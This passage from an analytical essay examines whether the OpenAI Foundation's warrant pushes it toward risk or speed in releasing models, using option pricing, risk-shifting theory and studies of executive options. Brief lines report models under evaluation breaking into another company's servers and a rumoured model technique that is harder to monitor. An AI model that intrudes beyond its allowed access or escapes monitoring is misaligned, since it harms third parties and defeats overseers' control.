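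The temptation arises entirely because the Foundation owns 26% of the shares but 100% of the warrant. If every shareholder held warrants in proportion to their shares, with 26% going to the Foundation, the warrants would not shift value between shareholders, and the $85 would disappear. Jensen and Meckling similarly argued that a manager who holds equal fractions of a company's debt and its shares gains nothing by shifting value between them.

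They also pointed out that lenders who expect the owner to gamble pay less for the debt, so on average the lenders lose nothing and the owner bears the cost. The people who bought OpenAI shares after October 2025 also knew of the warrant and presumably paid somewhat less because of it, but without knowing its size they could only guess at the discount. Once they have paid, the accuracy of their guess doesn't change the Foundation's incentive.

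### Which risks raise the warrant's value

Extra risk makes the warrant more valuable only if some of that risk reaches past the strike price. If the gamble led to $9 or $3 a share instead of $12 or nothing, the average would still be $6, but the warrant would pay nothing in either case because both prices are below the strike price. Rasmusen (2007) challenges the textbooks on this point in *When Does Extra Risk Strictly Increase an Option's Value?* Merton's theorem shows only that extra risk doesn't lower an option's value.

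Rasmusen also shows that an option can be worth less on an asset with a higher variance, a standard measure of spread. Suppose one asset has an 80% chance of being worth $7 and a 20% chance of being worth $12. Another has a 20% chance of being worth nothing and an 80% chance of being worth $10. Both average $8, but the second has four times the variance. An option to buy at $11 is worth 20 cents on the first asset and nothing on the second. Rasmusen has since acknowledged that some of the paper's new theorems are false, but anyone can check this example by hand.

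As a warrant holder, the Foundation benefits only from risks with a very large upside. A strategy that risks ruining the company for a somewhat better ordinary result adds nothing to the warrant's value, and can reduce it by taking away the chance of an extraordinary result.

Jagannathan (1984), in *Call Options and the Risk of Underlying Securities*, found a further exception. A riskier share can have a less valuable option if Merton's assumptions about how the market prices possible payoffs don't hold. Rasmusen explains that an option may pay most when investors are already rich and an extra dollar matters less to them. An AI boom big enough to multiply OpenAI's share price by ten would probably also make many investors rich, so simple averages like the $85 above may overstate what the market would pay for the gamble.

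### Vega and the exchange rate between risk and value

The Black-Scholes formula measures risk by volatility, and raising it always stretches the range of possible prices further past the strike. An option's vega is the change in its value when volatility rises by one percentage point and the share price stays the same. An ordinary share has a vega of zero. For a call option, vega is

S × φ(d₁) × √T / 100,

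where φ is the height of the bell curve at d₁ and the other symbols are those of the pricing formula. With a share price of $1, a strike of $10, fifteen years to run and 50% volatility, that comes to 1.5 cents. At the end of 2025, the warrant covered about $72 billion of shares, on the 50% reading of the filing, so each extra point of volatility was worth about $1.1 billion to the Foundation.

Raising volatility from 50% to 60% increases the value of one warrant share from 37.1 cents to 51.9 cents. On $72 billion of shares, that adds about $10.6 billion to the warrant's value.

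A 5.6% fall in the share price would cancel the $10.6 billion gain from ten more points of volatility. Each 1% fall costs the Foundation $1.4 billion on its $140.2 billion of ordinary shares and about $0.5 billion on the warrant, or about $1.9 billion in total. If the Foundation cared only about the market value of its holdings, it would accept any fall smaller than 5.6% in exchange for the added volatility, but it would accept no fall if it held only ordinary shares.

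If the share price fell by 5.6%, the ordinary shares would lose about $30 billion in total. $8 billion of that would move into the warrant, and the other $22 billion, roughly 4% of the combined value of the shares and the warrant, would be destroyed. If the riskier strategy destroyed no value, the share price would still fall by 1.8% as value moved into the warrant, and the Foundation would gain about $7 billion overall.

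These figures depend on how the Foundation's accountants reached $26.8 billion. If they assumed 40% volatility, the warrant covers more shares, and the acceptable fall for ten extra points of volatility is 9%. If they assumed 60%, it is 3.7%. If $26.8 billion is the price of the shares the warrant covers, instead of the warrant's value, it is about 2.5%.

A ten-point rise in volatility is also a very large change, because it has to last all fifteen years. If volatility rose to 60% for one year and then returned to 50%, the average over the warrant's life would rise by only 0.7 points. That would add about $800 million to the warrant's value, which a 0.4% fall in the share price would cancel. Most board decisions, such as whether to approve a large data center or an acquisition, look more like a year of extra risk than a permanent change in the company.

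The comparison with plain shares assumes that the company has little debt. If it borrowed heavily, its ordinary shares would become an option on its assets, as in the lenders' example, and every shareholder would gain something from risk at the lenders' expense. The warrant would then be an option on an option. Black and Scholes warned that their formula can't price this, because the volatility of the shares would no longer be constant.

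### How the pull changes with time and price

The incentive to take risk changes over time. Suppose it is late 2038, two years before expiration, and the share price is eight times its starting level. The Foundation's ordinary shares are worth a little over $1 trillion, assuming it has sold none. Raising volatility from 50% to 60% for the remaining two years would add about $30 billion to the warrant, almost three times the gain in 2025. But the Foundation now has far more to lose on its shares, so it would accept a fall of only 2.2% in the share price in exchange for the added volatility.

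The table repeats the calculation for other dates and prices, with the same number of warrant shares. It shows the largest fall in the share price that the Foundation would accept in exchange for ten extra points of volatility.

| Date and share price | If the extra volatility lasts one year | If it lasts until expiration |
| --- | --- | --- |
| End of 2025, at the starting price | 0.4% | 5.6% |
| End of 2026, at 2.1 times the starting price | 0.4% | 4.7% |
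| Late 2038, at 2.1 times | 0.4% | 0.9% |
| Late 2038, at 8 times | 1.1% | 2.2% |
| Late 2038, at 20 times | 0.4% | 0.7% |

The right-hand column shrinks mostly because less time remains for taking risks. The middle column is a better guide to a particular decision. It shows that the incentive to take risk is about two and a half times as strong in 2038, at eight times the starting price, as it was at the beginning. Extra spread in outcomes adds most to the warrant's value when the price is somewhat below the strike. At 2.1 times the starting price with two years left, even a wide spread rarely reaches the strike. At 20 times, the warrant is almost certain to pay, so it behaves like ordinary shares again.

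The table assumes that volatility is still 50% in 2038, though a mature company's volatility might be much lower by then. This assumption makes little difference. Raising volatility from 30% to 40% for two years at eight times the starting price gives an acceptable fall of 2.3%.

The incentive for risk is strongest just before the warrant expires, when the share price is exactly at the strike. Suppose the thousand-share company were worth $10,000 the day before expiration and could make a bet that would leave it worth either $12,000 or $8,000. The Foundation would accept the bet even if it reduced the company's value by 2.8% on average. That is an uncomfortable amount to lose on a single day's decision, though a company in that position would have few ways to make such a bet.

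### Warrants in the hands of lenders

Elsewhere in finance, warrants are seen as a way to discourage risk-taking. Jensen and Meckling suggested in 1976 that lenders could protect themselves from reckless owners by asking for warrants along with their debt. The lenders would then share in any windfall, so the owners would gain less from taking risks to get one. Green proved a version of this in 1984.

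To see how warrants can remove the incentive to gamble, suppose the company owes $2,000 and has the same two plans as before. With ordinary debt, the steady plan leaves the shareholders $4,000. The gamble gives them an even chance of $10,000 or nothing, which averages $5,000, so they prefer it. The lenders would get $2,000 for certain under the steady plan but an average of $1,000 under the gamble. Now give the lenders warrants that entitle them to a third of any value above $6,000. If the gamble succeeds, the lenders receive $4,000 and the shareholders $8,000. The shareholders then average $4,000 and the lenders $2,000 under either plan, so the shareholders no longer gain by gambling.

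In Green's model, the people who choose the company's strategy give up part of the upside. At OpenAI, the other shareholders give it up, and the Foundation, which appoints the directors, receives it. The warrant does make the other shareholders slightly more cautious, and in the steady-versus-gamble example they prefer the steady plan by $85. The warrant would therefore restrain risk if they, rather than the Foundation, appointed the directors.

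The other difference is what else the warrant holder owns. A lender shares in heavy losses but gets no more than the agreed repayment when things go well, so adding warrants gives it some upside to balance the downside. The Foundation's ordinary shares already gain and lose in equal measure, so its warrant has nothing to balance and tips it toward risk. Control alone would not have reversed Green's result, because in the example lenders with both debt and warrants would be indifferent between the plans even if they ran the company.

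Green's solution also depends on timing. François, Hübner and Papageorgiou (2009), in *A Dynamic Model of Risk-Shifting Incentives with Convertible Debt*, point out that Green assumes the parties write the contract when the risky opportunity appears. Real contracts last for years, and by the time an opportunity arrives, the company's value may have changed so much that the terms no longer work as intended. In their model, a game between shareholders and holders of convertible debt (debt that can be exchanged for shares), the shareholders sometimes take the risk anyway. If the convertible holders move first, they may also convert early, giving up part of their option's value to share in the gains at the ordinary lenders' expense.

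Companies do seem to use convertible debt to curb risk-taking. *Convertible debt and shareholder incentives* (Dorion, François and colleagues, 2014) found that firms are more likely to issue it than ordinary debt when their shareholders have more to gain from risk. But the early conversion in François and colleagues' model is the closer parallel to the Foundation, because a contract that restrains risk when its holder is a passive lender can encourage it when the holder can act strategically.

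The parallel also suggests a problem with the warrant's fixed terms. The recapitalization set the strike in 2025, so the incentive in 2038 will depend on the share price at that time. Nobody chose the 1.1% in the table as a suitable incentive for a company at eight times its starting price.

### How far a purely financial holder would go

The steady-versus-gamble example understates in one respect how much the warrant favors risk, because the gamble's best outcome is only a little above the strike. Suppose the gamble instead offered a 10% chance of a company worth $60,000 and a 90% chance of nothing. The company's average value would still be $6,000, but the Foundation's average payoff would be $1,986, or 27% more than under the steady plan. The Foundation would favor the gamble until the chance of success fell below 7.9%, at which point the company's average value would be 21% lower than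 under the steady plan.

But no matter how high the share price goes, the warrant can't lift the Foundation's ownership in this example above 390 of 1,130 shares, or 34.5%. A gamble that reduces the company's average value by more than about a quarter therefore can't benefit the Foundation, because 34.5% of the less valuable company would be worth less than 26% of the original. The threshold for that loss ranges from 21% to 36% across the warrant sizes that fit the filing.

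Jensen and Meckling's entrepreneur has almost no such limit. Suppose the owner puts in $10,000 and lenders put in $100 million, and the company takes on a project with one chance in a thousand of being worth $200 million and otherwise worth nothing. Ignoring interest, the owner's average payoff would be $100,000, ten times the stake, even though the project reduces the company's average value by 99.8%. The Foundation is more limited because its large block of ordinary shares loses 26 cents of every dollar the company loses.

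OpenAI's need for outside money restrains risk-taking somewhat. Jensen and Meckling observed that an owner known for gambling at other people's expense raises capital on worse terms, and OpenAI raises capital often. They added that this restraint weakens toward the end, when few future deals remain to protect. For the warrant, that would be the late 2030s, when the incentive to take risks would also be strongest if the share price were near the strike.

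For a holder that cares only about money and is neutral about risk, the warrant usually adds little to the value of a riskier strategy. A year of extra volatility is usually worth less than half a percent to the Foundation, and no board can estimate a strategy's value that precisely. The Foundation would accept a 5.6% lower company value only for a gamble that lasts fifteen years. The exception is a plan that would most likely ruin the company but might make it one of the most valuable in history. For such a plan, a purely financial Foundation could rationally give up a fifth of the company's value. These figures count only changes in the company's value, not harm to the public.

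## Does the warrant reward speed over caution?

A company can take large financial risks that endanger only its investors. Critics of the warrant worry mainly about risks to everyone else, so they focus on how soon the company releases powerful models and how much it tests them first.

Not For Private Gain argued briefly in November 2025 that the warrant's trigger, which it took to be a tenfold rise within fifteen years, "creates an incentive for the nonprofit to favor speed" where caution might serve the public better. It said this could bias the SSC's decisions about releasing models, but gave no figures. The SSC can halt a release even when the company's own risk thresholds would allow it, and its chair has testified that the committee formally requested two delays.

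Tyler Whitmer, a lawyer who co-wrote the statement, discussed the committee that month on the 80,000 Hours podcast episode *OpenAI: The nonprofit refuses to die* (2025). The host, Rob Wiblin, suggested that the SSC's members would need a lot of nerve to block a powerful model when Microsoft and others had hundreds of billions of dollars at stake. That pressure comes from other shareholders, but if the critics are right, the warrant also gives the Foundation its own reason not to block a model.

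OpenAI made the opposite case when it announced the deal. Taylor wrote that the Foundation's stake will be worth more as the company succeeds, and that the Foundation will use it to pay for philanthropy. On its structure page, OpenAI says the Foundation's shareholding aligns long-term incentives "around impact and growth". According to OpenAI's write-up of a forum event that week, chief strategy officer Jason Kwon argued that money for computing power could decide whether the company drives technological change or is just one of the firms involved. Joshua Achiam, the head of mission alignment, said that with the Foundation's new resources "great things can start happening much sooner".

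A more valuable company makes the Foundation richer. But OpenAI's argument also depends on the company becoming more valuable by benefiting people. That is plausible for customers, who can stop paying for a product that lets them down, but much less plausible for people harmed by a model they never chose to use.

### A higher price, a wider range of prices and earlier growth

Releasing a model with less testing could affect the share price in several ways, and the Foundation's two holdings respond differently to each. It could raise the price investors expect in 2040 by winning customers from rivals, widen the range of possible prices by making an accident more likely, or bring growth forward without changing the eventual price.

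| Change in the company's prospects | Foundation's ordinary shares | Warrant |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Higher expected price in 2040 | Gain | Gain |
| Wider range of prices, same average | No change | Gain, if the range reaches past the strike |
| Same price in 2040, reached earlier | Gain only on shares sold before 2040 | No change |

The last row matters most for the criticism, because earlier growth is the most literal meaning of speed. Suppose the share price in the thousand-share example either reaches $12 in 2032 and stays there until 2040, or grows steadily and reaches $12 only in October 2040. If the Foundation sells ten shares every October from 2033 to 2039 to pay for grants, it raises $840 in the first case and $457 in the second.

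The Foundation's financial reason to want growth soon comes from the ordinary shares it plans to sell, which for now are a small part of its holdings. Taylor announced an initial commitment of $25 billion, less than a tenth of what the Foundation's shares are worth at the November 2026 price. If the Foundation raised all of that by selling shares, a 1% higher sale price would bring in an extra $250 million.

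Achiam's point about good things happening sooner supports holding shares that the Foundation can sell now, not a contract that pays nothing before 2040. Not For Private Gain notes that OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, expects the company to have an internal system he would call AGI by the end of 2026. If the Foundation's grants matter most in the years around AGI, money received fourteen years later is worth less to its mission than the option formula implies.

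### The price of a delay

Most delays would probably also lower the expected share price in 2040 a little. By the end-of-2025 figures quoted on Slashdot, a 1% fall in the share price costs the Foundation $1.4 billion on its ordinary shares and $0.35 billion to $0.48 billion on the warrant, so the ordinary shares account for 75% to 80% of the loss.

At the November 2026 share price, a 1% fall would cost the Foundation about $2.7 billion on its shares and $0.8 billion to $1.4 billion on the warrant. Canceling the warrant would therefore cut the loss by a quarter to a third. The incentive that critics attribute to the warrant comes mostly from the 26% stake and would exist without the warrant. There is a tension here in Not For Private Gain's 2025 statement, which also says the group would have been pleased if the stake and the warrant together had matched the value of the nonprofit's old rights.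 A larger holding of either kind would increase the Foundation's loss if caution lowered the share price.

If a delay did no lasting damage, the company would have to sell nothing for three months, and save nothing on its costs, to lose 1% of its value. According to Deutscher, its net revenue was running at $50 billion a year at the end of the third quarter of 2026. Three months of that is $12.5 billion, which is 1% of a $1.25 trillion company. Delaying one model wouldn't stop all sales, because customers would keep paying for the older ones.

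A delay becomes expensive when the company loses its position because customers, researchers or investors leave and don't return. If a three-month delay left the company three months behind for good, then at 12% annual growth, roughly the rate needed to reach the strike by 2040, the share price would always be about 3% lower than without the delay. That would cost the Foundation about $8 billion on its shares today and $2.5 billion to $4.3 billion on the warrant.

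Blocking a model altogether could cost the Foundation about as much. The page for the 80,000 Hours episode refers to releases worth tens of billions of dollars. If a release is worth $30 billion to the company, blocking it would reduce the company's value by 2.4%, and the Foundation would lose about $6.6 billion on its shares and $2.0 billion to $3.4 billion on the warrant. For comparison, the Foundation said in March 2026 that it planned to spend at least $1 billion over the following year.

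A little evidence suggests that OpenAI can recover from a slowdown. Deutscher reports that OpenAI's president, Greg Brockman, described a slowdown in the first half of 2026, followed by faster growth after the launch of GPT-5.6 Sol in June. By November, new investors were paying about 45% more per share than in the spring. But this was a commercial slump in a booming market, so it may not be a good guide to what would happen if OpenAI delayed for safety reasons while its rivals continued.

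### A delay in 2026 and a delay in 2039

If the company can make up lost ground, the timing of a delay greatly affects the warrant's value, which depends on the share price at one moment in October 2040. Suppose the thousand-share company is on course to be worth $12,000 at that moment, a three-month delay puts it 3% behind, and half of any gap closes every two years. As before, the Foundation has 260 shares and a warrant on 130 more at $10, and the table allows for dilution.

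| Three-month delay | Company's value in October 2040 | Foundation's loss with shares only | Foundation's loss with shares and warrant |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| In October 2026 | $11,997 | Less than $1 | Less than $1 |
| In October 2039 | $11,745 | $66 | $88 |
| In either year, if the gap never closes | $11,640 | $94 | $124 |

If the company catches up at this rate, a delay in 2026 has almost no effect by 2040, because the company has fourteen years to recover. The same delay in 2039 still has most of its effect when the warrant expires. The Foundation's ordinary shares can recover after October 2040 as the gap continues to close, so much of the $66 loss is temporary. The extra $22 loss is permanent because the warrant will have expired.

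The table treats the share price as a running measure of the company's progress, but investors look ahead. If they understand that a delay is temporary, the price should fall only by the profit the company loses in the meantime. A deadline in 2040 would then put little pressure on the Foundation. The pressure is greater if investors can't tell why the company has delayed, because they may suspect that the model failed its safety tests or that a rival has pulled ahead.

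The deadline effect also depends on the share price. With one year left and 50% volatility, the warrant adds 8% to the Foundation's loss on its shares from a delay if the price is five times its starting level, 35% at ten times and 53% at twenty times. If the company has done only moderately well by 2039, the warrant will be nearly worthless and will add almost nothing to that loss.

The worst case would be a release due shortly before the warrant expires. Suppose the SSC could approve a model in September 2040 or ask for three more months of tests, and the share price would fall 3% if it waited. In the example, the warrant would add $31 to the Foundation's loss, which corresponds to about $15 billion for a company that started at $500 billion. The loss would be that large only if the contract used the price at a single moment. OpenAI hasn't said whether it uses the price on one day or an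 average over several months. An average would make the timing of a single release less important.

### Speed for the sake of the mission

The Foundation could also favor speed for non-financial reasons. On the podcast, Wiblin made the best case he could for the new structure. A board member who trusts the SSC might think that OpenAI faces stronger constraints than some of its rivals, and might therefore want it to stay at the frontier. On this view, a less careful company would lead if OpenAI fell behind, so caution that made OpenAI lose its position could make the world less safe.

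Wiblin didn't accept the premise. He rated OpenAI's record on safety below Anthropic's and probably below Google's. Whitmer replied that the mission is to ensure AGI is safe and benefits everyone, and that being first is a different goal.

Their disagreement matters for the warrant because a director who believes Wiblin's argument would favor speed in good faith, and the warrant would reward the same choice. Nobody outside the board could tell from a decision to release a model whether a director was motivated by that argument or by the money. The directors themselves might find it hard to tell, since acting on the belief that OpenAI must stay ahead also makes the Foundation richer.

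The two motives would diverge if OpenAI had to honor the "stop-and-assist" commitment in its Charter, a statement of principles. The Charter commits OpenAI to stop competing with, and start helping, a safety-conscious project that shares its values and comes close to building AGI first. If doing so halved the company's value, then at the November price the Foundation would lose about $137 billion on its shares. Assuming 50% volatility, it would also lose about $46 billion on the warrant, which would increase its loss by about a third.

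### Financial risk and danger to the public

Danger to the public is a different quantity from volatility, and the two can move in opposite directions.

Many of OpenAI's risks threaten only the people who finance it. Deutscher cites a report that the company has committed to more than $665 billion of chips and data centers. If demand for AI disappoints, those commitments could ruin shareholders and hurt suppliers, but they won't help anyone build a weapon. Research carries a similar risk. At the forum event, Kwon described running the company on "a path of discovery and surprise", in which the current project may be gone three months later. A warrant holder benefits from that kind of uncertainty, which gives the public no particular reason for fear.

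A choice that looks safe to investors can be dangerous. Not For Private Gain's September 2026 report mentions a rumor that OpenAI's Astra model uses a technique that makes it smarter and cheaper to run but harder to monitor. If the rumor is true, the technique would cut costs every quarter and might make profits steadier. But a model could also do something harmful that its developers would otherwise have caught, and investors would see no sign of that danger unless the harm happened.

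Cybersecurity tools raise a similar problem. According to Deutscher, the company's engineers used its new GPT-6 Cyber model to develop 948 ways of exploiting flaws in Linux. Selling such a model to companies that want to defend themselves is an ordinary, growing business. If an attacker used it to shut down a hospital, most of the loss would fall on the hospital and its patients.

A warrant holder can favor volatility without favoring danger. Uncertainty about the data centers raises the warrant's value as much as a reckless release does. A holder of plain shares would also profit from a model that is cheaper but harder to monitor.

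### A small chance of catastrophe

The criticism is most serious when a release will probably go well but could go disastrously wrong. Suppose the thousand-share company has a new model shortly before the warrant expires. If it spends three more months on tests, it will be worth $11,640 at expiration. If it releases the model now, there is a 99% chance that it will be worth $12,000 and a 1% chance of a catastrophe that leaves it worthless and does $100,000 of harm to other people. The equivalent harm for a company that started at $500 billion would be $50 trillion.

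| | Test for three more months | Release now, no catastrophe | Release now, catastrophe | Release now, on average |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Whole company | $11,640 | $12,000 | $0 | $11,880 |
| Foundation, if it had only its shares | $3,026 | $3,120 | $0 | $3,089 |
| Foundation, with shares and warrant | $3,166 | $3,290 | $0 | $3,257 |
| People outside the company | $0 | $0 | −$100,000 | −$1,000 |

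Releasing now is worth $240 more to the shareholders as a group and costs everyone else an average of $1,000. A Foundation that cared only about money would still prefer to release now, because it would gain about $60 on average with its shares alone and about $90 with the warrant.

The Foundation's holdings can't be worth less than nothing. If the harm were $1 million instead of $100,000, the last row would change but the Foundation's rows would stay the same. Ordinary shares can't be worth less than nothing either, because shareholders don't have to pay a company's debts or damages out of their own money. The public is in the position of the lenders in Jensen and Meckling's argument, except that it never agreed to lend and receives no interest.

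The warrant raises the chance of catastrophe that a Foundation concerned only with money would tolerate. With shares alone, it would release the model immediately if the chance was below 3.0%. With the warrant as well, the threshold is 3.8%. Someone who owned only the warrant would accept up to 18%, because the three-month delay reduces the warrant's payoff from $230 to $189. The combined threshold stays close to 3% because the Foundation's ordinary shares are worth much more than the warrant. For a delay that costs 3%, the threshold in this example never exceeds 4%, wherever the price ends up relative to the strike.

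The effect is even smaller today. At the November 2026 price, the Black-Scholes values give a threshold of 3.2% to 3.5% for a delay that costs 3%, compared with 3.0% for shares alone.

Thresholds of 3.0% and 3.8% are both far too high when the harm could run to tens of trillions of dollars. If the harm is $100,000, releasing the model is worthwhile for shareholders and the public together only if the chance of catastrophe is below about 0.3%. Owning shares in a company that doesn't pay for all the harm it causes raises the threshold from 0.3% to 3.0%, and the warrant raises it further to 3.8%.

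### When the stake would deter the Foundation

Defenders of the warrant can reply that a catastrophe would wipe out both the warrant and the Foundation's own stake, now worth about $270 billion. In the example, the prospect of that loss would lead the Foundation to refuse a 5% chance of catastrophe in return for a 3% gain. To avoid a delay that costs only 1%, it would accept at most about a 1.3% chance of catastrophe. As a rule of thumb, the Foundation's holdings deter it from any risk where the chance of catastrophe is clearly larger than the percentage gain in the share price.

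This protection is useless against catastrophes that are improbable but very large, as the example shows. It also depends on the catastrophe ruining the company. Suppose the company lost only 20% of its value, because a court blamed the customer who misused the model, or because the government depended on the company too much to let it fail. A Foundation that cared only about money would release the model immediately unless the chance of catastrophe was above about 15%. The warrant hardly changes that figure, which depends much more on whether the company would bear the cost of the harm.

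Harm may also come to light too late to affect the warrant's payout, because some harms take years to appear or to trace to a particular model. If a model released in 2038 caused harm that was discovered only in 2042, the warrant would already have paid out. Settlement in shares would reduce this problem a little, because the Foundation would still own the new shares when the harm became known, unless it had sold them.

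A catastrophe on the largest scale would harm the directors, their families and everything the Foundation exists to protect. The prospect of that harm is a stronger deterrent than any loss of money, but it would be just as strong if the Foundation owned nothing.

### When caution raises the company's value

Caution sometimes makes money, and the Foundation's shares and warrant then both reward it. The delay calculations leave this out because they assume that caution costs money. Deutscher attributes the company's recent growth to its enterprise business, where sales more than doubled in a year. Businesses that build a model into their own products have good reason to avoid a supplier whose models misbehave. An accident could also bring lawsuits or a law that restricts the whole industry. If extra tests removed the 1% chance of catastrophe in the example without delaying the release, the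 Foundation would gain $31 on its shares and another $2 on the warrant.

The law also penalizes recklessness, though so far only some kinds. Not For Private Gain's September report explains that OpenAI can face penalties under California's AI safety law, SB 53, if it breaks its own Frontier Governance Framework. That framework largely covers models the company has released to outsiders. OpenAI's older Preparedness Framework also covers models used inside the company, but breaking it doesn't carry the same penalties. A company that responded only to fines would therefore take more care with the models it releases than with those it uses internally.

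The summer of 2026 was a rough test of whether investors reward caution. In July, OpenAI disclosed that models it was evaluating had broken into another company's servers. When Astra approached a critical level of hacking ability, OpenAI paused some of its training and testing, and it restarted its largest training run on 28 August. The share price rose strongly between the spring and November, and neither the pause nor the security failure did it visible lasting damage. This supports the view that short delays do little harm to the share price, but it weakens the idea that carelessness will lower it. Rapid revenue growth may have hidden the effects of both.

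The warrant can give the Foundation an incentive to reject caution even when caution makes the company more valuable on average, as in the example where the gamble had a 48% chance of success and a lower average value than the steady plan. This happens only when caution gives up the best outcomes along with the worst. Better testing or stronger security usually doesn't give up the best outcomes, since a company that avoids accidents can still grow tenfold. Keeping the most capable models off the market might, and honoring the stop-and-assist commitment would.

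## Do people who hold options take more risk?

The calculations so far assume a holder who cares only about the average payoff. But most people would take a certain $1 million over an even chance of $2 million or nothing, because a second million would improve their lives less than the first. Economists call this preference risk aversion. A risk-averse person may respond to an option by taking less risk, so the warrant's convexity alone doesn't determine how its holder will behave.

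### How an option can make its holder more cautious

A common way to model risk aversion is to value money by its logarithm, so that every doubling of wealth counts the same. Going from $1,000 to $2,000 is worth as much as going from $2,000 to $4,000. Someone with these preferences values an even chance of two amounts at the square root of their product. An even chance of $1,000 or $4,000 averages $2,500, but this person would trade it for a guaranteed $2,000.

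Lambert, Larcker and Verrecchia (1991), in *Portfolio Considerations in Valuing Executive Compensation*, analyzed managers' pay on the assumption that managers are risk-averse. An option behaves like shares bought partly with borrowed money, so its value swings by a larger percentage than the share price does. A manager who dislikes those swings may want a steadier company. Shue and Townsend (2017), in *How Do Quasi-Random Option Grants Affect CEO Risk-Taking?*, describe two opposing effects that Stephen Ross set out in 2004. The convexity effect makes risk attractive because the holder shares in gains and escapes some losses, while the magnification effect makes risk unattractive because the option exposes the holder to larger swings.

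Both effects appear in the thousand-share company. Suppose a holder with logarithmic preferences owns 260 shares, a warrant on 130 more at $10, and nothing else, shortly before the warrant expires. The table gives the certain amount the holder would accept in place of each gamble, allowing for dilution.

| Choice for the company | Holder owns | Certain plan | Value placed on the gamble | Decision |
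| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| $8,000 for certain, or an even chance of $4,000 or $15,000 | Shares only | $2,080 | $2,014 | Refuse |
| | Shares and warrant | $2,080 | $2,121 | Accept |
| $15,000 for certain, or an even chance of $10,000 or $23,000 | Shares only | $3,900 | $3,943 | Accept |
| | Shares and warrant | $4,326 | $4,292 | Refuse |

When the company is worth $8,000, the warrant makes the holder more willing to gamble, because it adds $426 to the good outcome and takes nothing from the bad one. At $15,000, it makes the same holder more cautious, because a fall to $10,000 would wipe out a payoff that the certain plan secures. That fall would cut the value of the shares alone by a third, but the combined value of the shares and warrant by 40%. The holder therefore turns down a gamble that would make the company worth 10% more on average.

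*Does Option Compensation Increase Managerial Risk Appetite?* (Carpenter, 2000) models a risk-averse manager who holds a call option on assets that the manager controls and can make riskier or safer at any time. If the assets lose most of their value, the manager takes more and more risk. In other circumstances, the manager takes less risk than they would with their own money, and adding more options reduces the risk further.

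Options that are unlikely to pay can still make a risk-averse person more willing to take risk. *CEO Compensation and Corporate Risk* (Gormley, Matsa and Milbourn, 2013) gives the example of a manager who is more risk-averse than the holder in the table and has a third of their wealth in ten-year options with a 20% chance of paying. This manager prefers a more volatile company than an equally wealthy manager who owns shares would.

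The warrant encourages risk for now, because its strike is almost five times the November 2026 share price. If the price climbed well past the strike before 2040, the warrant could make a risk-averse holder cautious. Chief Executive's *Stock Market's Rise May Be Producing Crop of Very Cautious CEOs* reports a similar effect in work by Martin, Gomez-Mejia and Wiseman, who found that gains on old options make executives careful. New grants still encourage those executives to take risks, though less strongly.

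### What CEOs did when their options changed

Companies whose CEOs hold more options tend to have more volatile share prices. That correlation is weak evidence that options cause risk-taking, because boards that want more risk may grant more options. A convincing test needs a change in option pay that is unrelated to the company's plans.

Shue and Townsend used companies' schedules for granting options to test whether options lead CEOs to take more risk. Many boards set a CEO's option grants for a cycle of about two years. Some fix the dollar value of each year's grant, which then jumps when a new cycle starts. Others fix the number of options, so the value of each grant moves with the share price. For CEOs with fixed values, Shue and Townsend used the length of the last cycle to predict the year of the next jump. For CEOs with fixed numbers, they used industry-wide changes in share prices,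 which no CEO controls, with the fixed-value CEOs as a comparison group. Their data cover CEOs of S&P 1500 companies from 1992 to 2010.

The two methods gave similar answers. When a CEO's new options were worth 10% more, the company's share price became 2.8% to 4.2% more volatile. For a typical company, that meant a rise from 29% to about 30%. In years when a new cycle began with a smaller grant, risk did not change significantly, which suggests that the options caused the increase, rather than the timing of the grant cycle.

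Nearly half of the extra volatility came from borrowing. The effects on investment were small and statistically uncertain. Much of the added risk therefore came from debt, which endangers shareholders and lenders but has little bearing on product safety. The effect on volatility was three to five times as large among CEOs whose new grant was big relative to the options they already held. It also looked about twice as large in finance and high technology as elsewhere, but there was too little data to rule out chance.

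Shue and Townsend limit their claim to moderate changes, of 10% to 15%, in ordinary options, almost all of which had a strike equal to the share price on the day of the grant. They say that very large grants to executives whose wealth is tied up in one company may reduce risk-taking. The warrant is very large and very far from its strike, so we can't confidently infer even the direction of its effect from their estimate.

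A much bigger change in option pay produced weaker results. Until December 2005, when the accounting rule FAS 123R ended the practice, American companies could grant ordinary options without recording an expense. *Stock Options and Managerial Incentives for Risk Taking* (Hayes, Lemmon and Qiu, 2012) estimates that options then fell by about 17 percentage points as a share of CEO pay. Companies replaced them largely with shares and bonuses, so CEOs still gained when the share price rose, but their pay became much less convex. If convexity drives risk-taking, the companies should have become more cautious, but the paper found little evidence of this in their investment, borrowing or share price volatility.

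That result is weaker than it looks. The rule applied to every company at once, as Shue and Townsend point out, which left no comparison group. Many companies also switched to shares that vest only if performance passes a threshold, and those have a convex payoff too. Gormley and colleagues add that people had debated the rule for years, and that over a hundred companies were already recording the expense by 2002. *The Causal Effect of Option Pay on Corporate Risk*, a narrower study of the same rule, suggests the opposite. It uses hand-collected data on oil and gas producers from 2003 to 2007, and finds that those that had paid their CEOs in options hedged much more against swings in oil and gas prices after the change.

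Gormley and colleagues' study comes closest to the SSC's position because it starts with the discovery of a danger. When the US government adds a chemical to its official list of carcinogens, companies whose workers have already handled it face unexpected lawsuits and new regulation. The study compared 143 such companies with 341 similar ones across five waves of listings between 1985 and 2004. After a listing, the variance of the exposed companies' share returns rose by about 60%. The increase was 50% larger at companies whose CEO had a vega one standard deviation higher. Those CEOs cut debt and research less and built up less cash.

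In the study by Gormley and colleagues, CEOs with more options were more tolerant of a financial risk, but it doesn't show whether they were more tolerant of harm to other people. The responses it measured did nothing to protect workers. A typical cautious CEO bought an unrelated business with steady cash flow, and shareholders tended to lose from the purchase. The study therefore doesn't settle whether a holder of convex claims will push back less when a new risk to people appears, as an SSC member reading it might worry.

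Boards began to grant CEOs less convex pay in the year the danger became known, although old options still made up nearly half of the CEOs' total vega three years later. Nobody can reduce the warrant's convexity this way unless the contract allows changes.

For *Swinging for the fences* (2007), Sanders and Hambrick studied whether the extra risk improved company performance. They measured the share of each CEO's pay that came from options over three years, how much the company invested in the fourth year and how it performed in the fifth. Companies whose CEOs got more of their pay in options tended to invest more and have more extreme results. According to BYU News' *BYU study*, the random sample covered 950 companies. Where options made up at least half of the CEO's pay, 10.1% of companies inflicted big losses on shareholders and 6.8% produced big gains. Where options made up a fifth or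 less, extreme gains outnumbered extreme losses. Sanders and Hambrick suspect that CEOs with many options give too little attention to early signs that a project is failing.

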